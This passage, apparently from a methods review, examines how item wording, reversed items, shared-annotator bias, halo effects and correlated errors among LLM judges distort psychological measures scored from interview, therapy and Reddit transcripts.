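Lin then tested real interviews: the 189 from his study of 880 raters, plus 86 conducted by a fully automated interviewer. All the interviewees had answered both the PHQ-8 and the PCL-C. He registered three tests and finalized the code before reading the item-level answers.

The two questionnaires have 25 items between them, which makes 300 pairs. Each pair has a correlation between its language scores, a correlation between people's own answers, and a similarity between its texts. Lin compared these lists of 300 numbers with one another. These are the results for the language scores from two embedding models:

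| Model and sample | Correlation with item texts | Correlation with self-report | With self-report, holding wording constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 189 interviews | .68 | .42 | .03 |
| MiniLM, 86 interviews | .63 | .36 | .13 |
| bge, 189 interviews | .69 | .47 | .12 |
| bge, 86 interviews | .65 | .21 | −.07 |

In all four cases, the structure of the language scores resembled the item texts more than it resembled self-report, and the differences were larger than chance would explain. The correlation of .42 with self-report is weaker evidence of validity than it appears, because shared item wording accounts for almost all of it. The structure of people's own answers also correlated .59 with the wording in the larger sample. If two lists correlate .68 and .59 with a third and have nothing else in common, they will correlate .68 × .59 = .40 with each other.

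The comparison is slightly biased against self-report, because correlations calculated from 189 people contain sampling error and similarities between fixed texts do not. Lin estimated the effect using rank correlations averaged over the two samples. After correction for sampling error, the language scores correlated at about .53 with self-report and .75 with wording, so sampling error explains only part of the gap.

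The interviewer's questions also added structure to the scores. In the 189 interviews, the question being answered explained a median of 11 per cent of the variance in an item's scores across answers, while who was answering explained 4 per cent. People who were asked different questions would therefore get different profiles whatever their symptoms. For his main test, Lin subtracted the average score of other people's answers to the same question, whitened the result, and checked whether any remaining structure matched self-report beyond what the item wording explained.

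He ran this test with the two embedding models and with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. The entailment model compared each answer with first-person statements such as "I have trouble falling asleep." Its score was the probability that the answer supported the statement minus the probability that the answer contradicted it. The three partial correlations were −.01, .03 and .05 in the larger sample and .01, −.10 and .12 in the smaller one, and none was statistically significant.

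This is good evidence against a strong effect but not against a moderate one. In simulated studies of 189 people, the test detected a strong trace of symptom structure 94 per cent of the time but a moderate trace only 15 per cent. If the true effect were moderate, Lin would most likely have found nothing in either sample. The entailment model's .12 in the smaller sample could be a hint of a moderate effect, since its exploratory interval ran from .02 to .16. But it fell to zero when Lin replaced the item texts with a different baseline, how each speaker's scores varied over the interview. That baseline is also flawed, since in his simulations it sometimes removed real symptom structure and even reversed its sign.

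### Giving people someone else's answers

Even a strong match between two patterns of correlations would not show that a model had given the right scores to the right people. Suppose Ana answered 3 to both sleep items, Ben answered 0 to both, and Carla answered 1 and 2. If a clerk swaps the names on Ana's and Ben's questionnaires, the correlation between the two items stays the same, because it is calculated from the same three pairs of answers, regardless of whose interview each pair belongs to.

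Lin demonstrated this by randomly reassigning the questionnaires among participants 1,000 times. For the entailment model, the structure of the language scores correlated .33 with the structure of self-report, both before the shuffling and after every shuffle. But the correlation between participants' language-based depression scores and the PHQ-8 totals paired with them was .54 with the correct questionnaires and near zero with shuffled ones (between −.15 and .14 in 95 per cent of shuffles).

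The .33 would have stayed the same with any data because of how the comparison works. Structural agreement is therefore never evidence about individuals, although it can still answer a question about a population, such as whether people describe two symptoms in similar contexts. The .54 was also bound to disappear, since a correlation between people's scores and strangers' answers should be near zero. The shuffle shows that the interviews and questionnaires were linked through the people, but not what linked them. For example, if depressed people gave longer interviews, a word count would also pass the test.

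Lin therefore controlled for the length of the interview and for how much people talked about the questionnaires' topics. The correlation fell only from .54 to .52 in the larger sample, and from .57 to .49 in the smaller one. This is the study's most favourable result, and it came from the same model whose symptom structure had not reliably matched self-report beyond the effect of wording. The embedding models did worse. MiniLM's depression scores correlated only .15 with PHQ-8 totals in the larger sample, and .07 after the same controls.

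The entailment model seems to have picked up general distress. Lin checked whether its score for a symptom matched a person's answer about that symptom better than it matched their answers about other symptoms. The average difference in correlation was .04 in the larger sample and close to zero in the smaller one. The embedding models showed the reverse, with no reliable difference in the larger sample and one of about .04 in the smaller one. A rough distress score could be of some use to a clinic. But a researcher who draws a network of symptoms from such scores, and reports that insomnia is linked to guilt, has very little evidence that the link exists in the patients.

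### Talking about trust and expressing trust

Wording causes a different problem when an instrument contains reversed items, where agreement indicates less of the construct. Fourteen of the 36 items in the Working Alliance Inventory are reversed. For example, a client who agrees with an item about feeling uncomfortable with the therapist should get a lower alliance score.

Embedding models are bad at telling a statement from its opposite. Yanitski and Westbury cite a widely used model that rated "I am the life of the party" as slightly more similar to "I keep in the background" (0.35) than to "I make friends easily" (0.32). In their own analysis of a 50-item personality questionnaire, opposite items from the same trait were about as similar on average (0.58) as items from different traits (0.57). Lin found the same problem with MiniLM and the alliance items, where positive items were as similar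 to reversed items (0.55 on average) as to one another.

An earlier version of his method depended on that distinction. Lin, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2024), in *COMPASS*, scored more than 950 therapy sessions one speaking turn at a time. They measured the similarity of each turn to all 36 items, added the similarities for positive items and subtracted those for reversed items. In their illustration, a client who says she feels "really understood and supported" gets a bond score of 1.41, while a client who talks about relaxation exercises gets −1.39. The scores look sensible, but all three clients in the illustration are satisfied, and none says that she feels misunderstood.

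Suppose a bond scale has nine positive items and three reversed ones, and a client says, "I felt judged when you asked about the diary." This sentence might have a similarity of about 0.5 to each of the twelve items, which would give it a score of 9 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 3. A remark about the bus, with a similarity of 0.1 to every item, would score 0.6. The complaint gets a higher bond score than the bus remark because it is about the relationship.

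Lin reanalysed the 786 therapy sessions that remained after he removed duplicates. The amount of talk about the relationship explained 91 per cent of the variance in clients' bond scores and 66 per cent in therapists'. Part of this correlation is automatic, because he calculated both measures from the same similarities, but it would not have held if the method could distinguish trust from distrust. Scores for tasks and goals had little to do with how much people talked about those subjects, so they don't simply reflect the amount of talk, but this doesn't show that they measure agreement.

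In the 2024 study, Lin and colleagues interpreted differences between clients' and therapists' scores as misalignment in the alliance. They reported a growing gap in the bond in sessions with suicidal patients and suggested that clinicians might work on rapport with them, but advised caution because there were only 12 such sessions. The re-analysis provides a more basic reason for caution, which is that across all sessions, the gap in bond scores correlated .94 with the gap in how much the two people talked about the relationship. A therapist who keeps asking how the client feels about the therapy, and a client who keeps answering with news of her week, would look misaligned on this measure even if they got on well.

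As further evidence, the 2024 study reported that a classifier using the alliance scores and embeddings of clients' words identified the condition being treated in 46 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. But people with anxiety and people with schizophrenia talk about different things, so a measure of topic could also help identify the condition.

### Scores that detect agreement and denial

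An entailment model can do better on reversed items because it estimates contradiction as well as support. In Lin's example, a client's remark had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with a statement of good alliance and 0.71 with its reversal. The entailment scores were 0.09 and −0.99, so the model detected the contradiction but barely detected the support.

To see whether this helps with whole sessions, Lin used two collections of counselling sessions that other researchers had labelled as high or low quality. He fixed his predictions in advance and named the second collection as the decisive one. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance:

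| Scoring method | 133 sessions | 184 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, observer items | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Text similarity, observer items | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Text similarity, as in the 2024 method | 0.78 | 0.65 |

In the first collection, the entailment scores were not clearly better than chance, and the old method, despite its faults, performed best of the three. That collection had only 23 low-quality sessions, so its figures are imprecise. In the second collection, the entailment scores distinguished good sessions from bad ones. Their advantage over text similarity with the same items was 0.117 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.001 to 0.232), which just missed Lin's criterion. Eight sessions in the second collection contained material from the first, but leaving them out did not weaken the result.

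The old method predicted quality in both collections, which suggests that good counsellors and their clients talk about different subjects from bad ones. A measure of topic can therefore predict quality without measuring alliance. In the second collection, the difference may instead be in session length, which correlated .45 with the old scores. Nobody in either collection had rated the alliance, so the same objection applies to the entailment scores, though less strongly. To show that these scores measure alliance, Lin would need sessions in which clients filled in the inventory.

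### The same pattern in people's own answers

Item wording also predicts how people answer questionnaires. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, point out that someone who agrees that today is Monday will almost certainly agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. They argue that much survey research on leadership and motivation finds connections like this. A person who says "I like to work here" will probably also say she doesn't want to quit, and researchers then report that job satisfaction predicts staff turnover.

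Arnulf and colleagues used text-analysis programs much simpler than today's to explain 79, 53 and 47 per cent of the variance in item correlations in three workplace surveys. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team used leadership theory to decide in advance which item pairs in one of the surveys should correlate negatively. They did this because the programs could not tell "It is raining" from "It is not raining". For a personality test, the programs explained only 0.4 per cent of the variance.

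Newer models predict correlations from item wording more accurately and work on personality items. In *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales* (2025), Hommel and Arslan trained a model to predict correlations from item texts. For new items, its predictions correlated .59 with the observed correlations between items and .84 with those between whole scales. Yanitski and Westbury used an embedding model without that training and got a correlation of .46 across the 1,225 item pairs of a personality questionnaire answered by 874,434 people. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* reports that 30 of the 42 items on a depression, anxiety and stress scale correlated most strongly with the item closest to them in meaning.

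Researchers disagree about whether an effect of item wording is a flaw. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) treats it as a possible flaw, because people may give similar answers to similar sentences even if the underlying constructs are unrelated. An older version of the argument concerned people's ratings of others. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, summarise seven studies that the anthropologists Shweder and D'Andrade had reviewed. When people rated others from memory, the pattern of correlations between traits correlated about .75 on average with the similarity of the trait words, but only about .25 with the correlations between behaviours recorded on the spot. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that raters had filled in the pattern from their knowledge of language.

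Romer and Revelle replied that the on-the-spot records were flawed. Observers had put each action in a single category, so an action recorded as "giving praise" did not also count as "offering encouragement", although it was plainly both. When their own observers rated each action on every category, the categories already overlapped in the immediate ratings, and memory added nothing to the overlap. On this view, ratings on similar words correlate because the words describe the same behaviour.

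A serious objection to treating wording as mere contamination is that a person's answers to two questions about sleep ought to agree, because both describe the same nights. When Lin holds wording constant, he removes this legitimate agreement along with any artefact, so his main test is strict. He acknowledges that removing a pattern does not prove it was a confound. The objection is more convincing for questionnaires than for scored speech. A person who answers both sleep items has at least thought about her own sleep, whereas the nurse with the blackout curtains gets two high scores without having any trouble sleeping.

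The most useful evidence comes from cases where people's answers group items differently from the item wording. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptom items in Japanese in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed one group in people's answers but not in the item texts. These symptoms probably occur together because of how bodies work. If scores from transcripts reproduced a grouping like this, item wording could not explain it.

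### Models that follow a prompt

Lin's derivation applies exactly only to text similarity. A model that reads a transcript and answers the PHQ-8 doesn't calculate p = A′e, and it can usually tell "I sleep fine" from "I can't sleep". Even the entailment model followed the wording much less than the embedding models did. The rank correlation between its structure and the item texts was .29, compared with about .74 for MiniLM. Lin reasonably says that larger models still need the same check when their prompts contain the items, but he did not test any, and we don't know how much of their structure comes from wording.

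*Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2024) reports results that a test of item wording would have to explain. GPT-4 estimated PHQ-9 answers from essays in which 955 people described whether they had been depressed. Its symptom scores correlated with one another at .23 to .78, and people's own answers at .38 to .78. The patterns were similar, except that GPT-4 linked suicidal thoughts too weakly to other symptoms and restlessness or slowness too strongly.

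GPT-4 found a symptom explicitly mentioned in only about a quarter of cases and had to infer the rest. When a writer had not mentioned low mood, for example, it relied heavily on whether they had mentioned losing interest in things. Some of the correlations between its scores must therefore reflect GPT-4's assumptions about which symptoms go together. Those assumptions may well be correct for most people, but they are not observations of the person who wrote the essay. A halo effect could also raise the correlations.

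The two patterns would still resemble each other if every essay were assigned to the wrong person. Better evidence comes from the 209 people whose essays experts had also rated. Their own PHQ-9 totals correlated .70 with GPT-4's estimated totals, and GPT-4's estimates for individual symptoms were on average .18 more accurate when the essay mentioned the symptom.

Lin suggests testing the role of wording by changing the wording of the items while keeping the speech the same, then changing the speaker while keeping the items the same. With a prompted model, researchers could write several versions of the 25 symptom items that clinicians consider equivalent, some with nearly identical sleep items and some with sleep items that share as few words as possible. If the correlation between the two sleep scores fell when only the words changed, the original wording had produced part of it. If the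 correlation stayed the same, the model might be responding to what people said about their sleep, or it might tend to score both items alike regardless of what they said. Interviews with people who have nightmares about a past event but otherwise sleep well would help separate these explanations.

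## Correlations between variables scored by the same model

Most researchers who score transcripts want to know how two variables are related, for example whether clients reveal more to an empathic therapist. If one model scores both variables, its errors can produce part of the correlation between them. Suppose a model overrates the alliance between a client and her therapist because both sound friendly. It would probably also overestimate her satisfaction with the therapy for the same reason. Across a thousand sessions, such scores for alliance and satisfaction would correlate even if clients' own ratings of the two did not. This is shared-annotator bias, in which the same rater's errors affect the scores for both variables and distort the correlation between them.

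### The size of the bias

Let A and B be the true values of two constructs in each session, with a correlation of ρ, and let I be the model's overall impression of the session. All three have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For now, suppose that the impression is unrelated to either construct. The model's two scores are

x = λA + γI + e₁

y = λB + γI + e₂

where λ is how strongly each score depends on its own construct, γ is how strongly it depends on the impression, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated random errors that bring the variance of each score to 1. The correlation between x and y is the average of their product. Products of unrelated terms average to zero, which leaves λ² times the average of AB (which is ρ) and γ² times the average of I² (which is 1). The observed correlation is therefore

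r = λ²ρ + γ².

With λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, each score correlates 0.7 with its construct, a good result by the standards of the comparisons with self-report, and the impression accounts for a quarter of its variance. The last column below shows what would happen if two raters with unrelated impressions scored one variable each:

| True correlation | One model scores both | Two unrelated raters |
|---|---|---|
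| −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Two unrelated constructs appear to correlate at 0.25, and a negative relationship appears as a weak positive one. With 1,000 sessions, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.25 is about 0.19 to 0.31, and more sessions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The observed correlation equals the true correlation when ρ = γ² / (1 − λ²), which here is 0.25 / 0.51, or about 0.49. When the true correlation is higher than that, the observed value is too low, because imperfect measurement weakens the correlation by more than the shared impression adds.

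The usual correction for unreliable scores can increase the error. Researchers divide the observed correlation by the scores' reliability, which they often estimate from repeated runs. If the same impression recurs in every run, the correlation between two runs is λ² + γ² = 0.74. Dividing the observed 0.35 by 0.74 gives 0.47, which is further from the true correlation of 0.20.

An impression can also raise one score and lower the other. If pleasant conversations get high scores for alliance and low scores for dependence, γ² enters with a minus sign, and the scores for two unrelated constructs correlate −0.25. A researcher could then report that a good alliance protects users from dependence. If the impression is partly correct and correlates 0.3 with each of two unrelated constructs, their scores correlate 0.46.

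An offset that is the same for every text does not affect a correlation. But if a supplier updated the model halfway through a study, and the new version scored both variables one standard deviation higher, two scores that were unrelated within each half would correlate 0.20 overall.

### Common method variance

Long before language models, psychologists knew this problem as common method variance, variation in scores that comes from the method of measurement. Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix of traits and methods to detect it. In the made-up example in which clients and a model both scored alliance and empathy, the model's two scores correlated .68. Client and model scores correlated .57 for the same trait and .22 for different traits. If clients and the model share no errors, the same-trait correlation equals λ₁λ₂ and the different-trait correlation equals λ₁λ₂ρ, where λ₁ and λ₂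 are the values of λ for the two methods and ρ is the true correlation between the traits. Dividing .22 by .57 gives an estimate of .39 for ρ, well below the model's .68.

Halo is one source of common method variance, and the impression in the derivation is a simple version of halo. Other sources don't require an overall impression. For instance, a model might score longer texts higher, whatever the prompt asks about.

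A correlation can be biased even if the model scores only one of the variables. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through the algebra for a comparison of two groups of equal size. Suppose a researcher compares alliance between therapist sessions and chatbot sessions, and the model scores the therapist sessions 0.2 points too high and the chatbot sessions 0.2 points too low. The model's average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by 0.4 points.

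High accuracy alone does not prevent this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model with 95 per cent accuracy can still bias results in any direction if its errors are related to the variables under study. Rare categories are especially vulnerable. Suppose that 5 per cent of 10,000 posts describe dependence on a chatbot, 5 per cent describe worsening symptoms, and the two are unrelated. A model labels all of these posts correctly but wrongly applies both labels to 300 gloomy posts that describe neither problem. Each label is 97 per cent accurate, yet the two labels correlate at 0.35.

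### Four causes

A correlation between two model scores can be misleading for at least four reasons. One is that a model's scoring tendencies carry over between prompts. A model that tends to score polite wording favorably may do so both when it scores alliance and when it scores satisfaction.

Asking for all the scores in one call also lets earlier scores influence later ones, because a language model generates its answer piece by piece and each piece depends on those before it. Once the model has written a 5 for alliance, a 5 for satisfaction may become more likely than it would have been in a separate call.

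Scoring both variables from the same text can mislead any rater. The client in the mood-diary session said "that sounds good" mostly to change the subject, and the remark could raise both scores whether a model or a person rates it. Adding a second rater doesn't remove this error if both raters read the same text.

The definitions of two variables can also overlap. If the prompt defines alliance partly as finding the work helpful, and satisfaction partly as finding the therapy helpful, a sentence saying that the therapy helped correctly counts towards both. Part of the correlation between the scores then comes from the definitions themselves. This resembles the effect of similar item wording, but it would remain even if the rater understood every text perfectly.

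### When both constructs affect the text

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina make a more general argument about texts, using a diagram in which a person's concern about safety and support for explainability both affect what the person writes. The model derives both scores from that text, which is a common effect of the two constructs, or a collider.

This can create an association in two ways. The simpler is leakage. A client may describe her therapist more warmly because her symptoms have improved, or describe her symptoms more hopefully because she likes her therapist. Suppose the alliance score has standardized loadings of 0.7 on alliance and 0.3 on improvement, and the improvement score has loadings of 0.7 on improvement and 0.3 on alliance. The scores will then correlate 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, even if the two constructs are unrelated and the model has no bias or overall impression of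 the client.

The other is collider bias in the strict sense, which arises when researchers select texts or control for their features. In a hypothetical group of 400 chatbot users, 100 have each combination of strong or weak bond and improved or unimproved symptoms, so bond and improvement are unrelated. Users write a post only if they have a strong bond, improved symptoms, or both. Half of the 200 posters with a strong bond have improved, compared with all 100 posters with a weak bond, so bond and improvement correlate −0.50 among the posts. If users instead posted mainly when they had both a strong bond and improved symptoms, or neither, the correlation would be positive.

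Batzdorfer and Santagiustina therefore used survey answers for both variables when they tested whether respondents who worried about safety also wanted explainability, and they found a strong association. Using survey answers avoids the problems with text, but the same respondents answered both questions, so their answering habits could also have contributed to the association.

### Alliance with AI on Reddit

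Several of these problems may affect *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026), a study of 5,126 Reddit posts about using AI for therapy or emotional support. Language models labelled whether each writer's bond with the AI was strong or weak and whether the AI's tasks and goals were aligned with the writer's needs. They also labelled the writer's sentiment towards the AI and opinions about its usefulness, quality and risks. Most labels included a "not mentioned" option.

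Aghakhani and Rezapour measured associations with Cramér's V. It runs from 0 to 1 and, for labels with two categories each, equals the size of the ordinary correlation:

| Label | V with sentiment | Posts | Model that assigned the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall alliance | 0.95 | 249 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Tasks | 0.93 | 2,414 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Goals | 0.79 | 1,954 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Bond | 0.12 | 855 | Gemini 3 Pro |
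| Risks | 0.43 | 2,902 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Influence of other people | 0.02 | 2,902 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Results of using the AI | 0.95 | 2,120 | GPT-5.2 |
| Trust | 0.91 | 764 | GPT-5.2 |
| Quality of responses | 0.90 | 1,981 | GPT-5.2 |
| Usefulness | 0.76 | 2,612 | GPT-5.2 |
| Ease of use | 0.40 | 538 | GPT-5.2 |

They conclude that people's engagement with AI depends more on its results and on tasks and goals than on the emotional bond alone.

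The alliance and sentiment labels, which had a V of 0.95, probably came from different models, although the prompt in the appendix requests every label in one reply. Aghakhani and Rezapour divided the labels between two models after comparing five models with human labels on 100 posts. They don't state which model labelled sentiment, but it was probably GPT-5.2, which had agreed best with the human labels on sentiment (F1 of 0.77, against 0.68 for Gemini). If so, the alliance and sentiment labels came from separate calls to different models, yet were as closely associated as any pair of labels that GPT-5.2 assigned. The shared text and the definitions are therefore more likely to explain the association than scoring by the same model.

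The label definitions overlap considerably. The task label depends on whether the AI is "helping through meaningful therapeutic actions". Someone who writes that ChatGPT helped her keep a journal is describing aligned tasks and also expressing a positive opinion of ChatGPT. The bond label overlaps less with sentiment because people can be attached to a chatbot and regret it. For example, one user's post about a Character.AI bot that fed his delusions during psychotic episodes was labelled as showing a strong bond, misaligned tasks and negative sentiment.

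The low value for bond is therefore some evidence against a strong halo effect. If one favourable impression had determined every label, bond would have followed sentiment too. Noisy labels probably don't explain the low value, because Gemini agreed with the human labels better on bond (F1 of 0.78) than on tasks (0.71).

Aghakhani and Rezapour also left out the 2,198 posts with neutral sentiment, 43 per cent of the total. This removed only 13 of the 262 posts with an overall alliance label, but about 750 of the roughly 3,170 with a task label. If the neutral posts with a task label split between aligned and misaligned in the same proportion as the others, including them would lower V from 0.93 to about 0.81.

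The overall alliance label has a different problem. It keeps only extreme cases, which can greatly exaggerate an association. A post counted as strongly aligned only if tasks and goals were aligned and the bond was strong, and as misaligned only if all three were negative. Just 179 posts met the first definition and 83 the second, so about 95 per cent of posts dropped out, including all the mixed cases. For example, if two normally distributed traits correlate 0.50, and a researcher keeps only the top and bottom 5 per cent on one trait and drops the middle 43 per cent on the other, V will be about 0.90.

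But tasks had a V of 0.93 without this restriction, so the overlap in definitions probably matters more here. Bond also contributed little, which the overall figure doesn't show. Tasks and bond may differ partly because Aghakhani and Rezapour defined tasks in terms of help and bond in terms of feeling. They also didn't measure engagement directly. Only 886 posts mentioned whether the writer intended to continue, so they treated positive sentiment as a sign of continued use. They describe the theories behind their labels as interpretive lenses and don't claim to have tested them.

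### Empathy and disclosure in 1,573 therapy sessions

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) separate the variables more carefully in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*. They tested whether clients disclose more after a therapist responds with empathy or asks an exploratory question. The comparison of six models with trained students, described earlier, comes from the same project. The main analysis covered 119,233 client turns in 1,573 recorded therapy sessions with 37 clients.

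Each construct had its own prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored the therapists' empathy and exploration, their rapport with clients, and how much clients disclosed. It had agreed poorly with students on fear, anxiety and depression, so the team used Gemini 3.5 Flash for the clients' emotions. The ICCs between the chosen models and the students were 0.81 for rapport, 0.78 for disclosure, 0.60 to 0.75 for the components of empathy and exploration, and 0.66 to 0.80 for emotions. These ICCs are for averaged ratings, and the ordinary correlations were lower, at 0.68 for rapport and 0.62 for disclosure.

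The therapist's empathy and exploration in one turn each predicted the client's disclosure in the next turn, with a standardised coefficient of 0.086. For sadness, anxiety, fear and depression combined, the coefficients were 0.118 for empathy and 0.078 for exploration. With so many turns, all four were statistically significant, but they are small, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

If these coefficients were simple correlations, a shared impression with γ = 0.29 would be enough to produce 0.086 without any real effect. The results don't point to GPT-4o-mini as the cause, though. It scored both therapist behaviour and disclosure, but the coefficients for emotions, which Gemini scored, were about as large. An impression of emotional seriousness would fit the results better than a general preference for pleasant conversations, because empathy was followed by slightly less enjoyment (−0.037).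 For example, in a conversation about a bereavement, a model might score the therapist as more empathic and the client as more open and sad.

The time lag gives some protection because a client's reply cannot have caused what the therapist said before it. The two main scores also concern different people's words, so one friendly phrase is less likely to raise both. Chen and colleagues standardised the scores within each client, which removes stable differences between clients, such as some being more open than others.

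The lag does not rule out causes that last for several turns. If a client starts talking about her father's death, the therapist responds with empathy, and the client then says more about it, the topic could explain both the empathy and the further disclosure. The analysis did not control for how much the client had disclosed just before the therapist spoke. Some prompts also included earlier dialogue for context. If the prompt for scoring disclosure included the therapist's remark, that remark could have affected both scores.

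Chen and colleagues used a longer lag for rapport, taking the score from the previous session. Rapport's coefficient for disclosure was −0.003 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.017 to 0.012). GPT-4o-mini scored both variables, so using one model does not guarantee a correlation when the sessions and prompts differ. Because the scores came from different sessions, a shared impression of one session could not have affected both.

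This doesn't show that rapport is irrelevant to disclosure. The analysis could detect only session-to-session changes within the same client, which the engagement scale in the German study also detected poorly. Another reason, Chen and colleagues suggest, is that they scored rapport with observer items, although their hypothesis was about the trust clients feel.

The result for rapport and emotions changed between versions of the study. The abstract of an earlier version, *Empirical Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), reports that rapport may help reduce inner distress. In the journal version, the coefficient is −0.017 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07). GPT-4o-mini originally scored both rapport and emotions, so switching to Gemini for the emotions might have removed an error shared by both sets of scores. More accurate emotion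 scores or changes in the statistical analysis could also explain the difference.

### Halo in models and people

More direct evidence on halo comes from tasks where both models and people scored several attributes. Sunkavalli, whose audit of essay marking showed large offsets, also examined the marks models gave for separate writing skills. Good writers tend to be good at several skills, so a raw correlation between marks is not evidence of halo. He therefore used a statistical model to remove the variation explained by essay quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of each skill, then correlated what was left.

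On the Brazilian essays, these leftover correlations averaged 0.26 for the 12 models. For trained people marking two sets of English essays, they were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. By this comparison, the models seemed to have at least as much halo as people. But the essays and rubrics were different, so Sunkavalli had 11 of the models mark the English essays on the same traits as the human raters:

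| English essays | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model had more halo than the more affected human rater on either set. The human raters' halo estimates also rose sharply, although their marks were the same, because Sunkavalli now analysed those marks together with the models'. Halo estimates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. He considers the question unresolved and acknowledges that he ran the second comparison only after seeing the first. These results provide no credible evidence that models have more halo than trained people, but the models clearly have some, and scoring each skill in a separate call roughly halved it.

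In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of AI-generated feedback to students, several of people's quality ratings correlated positively with one another, while most pairs of the model's ratings had correlations near zero. This looks like less halo in the model, but people rated 200 pieces of feedback and the model rated a different 2,000. Nearly all the feedback was also so fluent that clarity ratings hardly varied, which may explain some of the near-zero correlations.

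Chen and colleagues' emotion scores are also mildly reassuring. Gemini rated nine emotions in response to one prompt, and the ratings formed four groups: sadness with anxiety, fear and depression; anger with contempt and disgust; surprise; and enjoyment. If the ratings had reflected only how negative a client sounded, sadness and anger would not have separated so clearly.

Different models may nevertheless share an impression that people don't. In Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 25 models answered a questionnaire about their own typical behaviour. They also replied to 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people and three of the 25 models rated the replies. (No model rated replies from its own company's models.) One of the five traits was responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user, engaging with the request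 and structuring the answer. These are the correlations for that trait:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' self-descriptions and model judges | 0.53 |
| Models' self-descriptions and human raters | 0.18 |
| Human raters and model judges | 0.59 |

If all three measures reflected only one common factor, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.18, which suggests that the self-descriptions and the model judges share something else, perhaps an idea of what a good assistant does. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have concluded that it worked reasonably well. Length, formatting and enthusiasm did not explain the result, since the correlation between self-descriptions and model judges was 0.67 after Contreras controlled for them.

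Contreras calls the result suggestive, which seems right. With only 25 models, the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was barely significant (p = 0.042), and Contreras did not correct for testing several traits. The data were also compatible with a single common factor. The other four traits don't clearly show the same pattern, and for verbosity the self-descriptions agreed more with people (0.40) than with model judges (0.20).

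Model judges and people differed more clearly in their verbosity ratings. The model judges' average ratings correlated 0.87 with the number of words each model wrote, compared with 0.44 for people's. If raters like these also considered length when scoring a second attribute, length alone would make the two scores correlate.

### Panels of similar models

Using several models seems an obvious way to reduce such errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on a simpler task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

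k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.391)

Nine judges are equivalent to 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 independent judges, and five are equivalent to 1.95. Adding more equally similar judges could not raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The figure for human annotators was 5.79.

A majority vote of the nine models was correct 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Complete agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed, and unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

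Averaging a panel's scores can even increase shared-annotator bias. In the earlier example, a single model with λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5 made two unrelated constructs appear to correlate 0.25. If nine such models had exactly the same impression of each session, their average scores would correlate 0.33, because averaging removes the random errors but not the impression. If half of the impression's variance were common to all the models and half specific to each one, the correlation would be 0.21. With the same split, having one model score the first variable and a different model score the second would give 0.125, which is less bias than averaging nine models that score both.

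Statistical methods can reduce the problem only under assumptions about what the models share. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) corrects a regression by using two measures of the same variable, but notes that their errors may not be independent if both measures come from the same pretrained model. *CARE: Confounder-Aware Aggregation for Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from shared biases without human ratings. For continuous scores, its method usually assumes that the strongest pattern shared across the models' scores is quality. That may be reasonable for answers to factual questions, but in therapy transcripts the strongest shared pattern might be how friendly the conversation sounds.

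Agreement within a panel of judges can't show whether their scores reflect quality or a shared error. Sunkavalli's *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (2026) adapts older models of method variance, treating each judge's score as a combination of quality, an error shared by all the judges and an error specific to that judge. If the same prompt misleads every judge, comparing their scores can't separate that mistake from the rest of their shared error. If the outside measure used to check the judges contains the same mistake to the same degree, the method counts that mistake as quality.

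Models are also likely to agree most on the variables that researchers often correlate with alliance. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared models from seven providers on transcripts of company calls. Sentiment was one of the two constructs with the highest agreement, while integrity and the specificity of what speakers said had the lowest. The high agreement may only mean that sentiment is easy to recognise in a text. A second model would then add little independent information about it, and if the speakers were politely hiding what they thought, both models would probably miss it.

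## Dependence and wellbeing measured in real chatbot conversations

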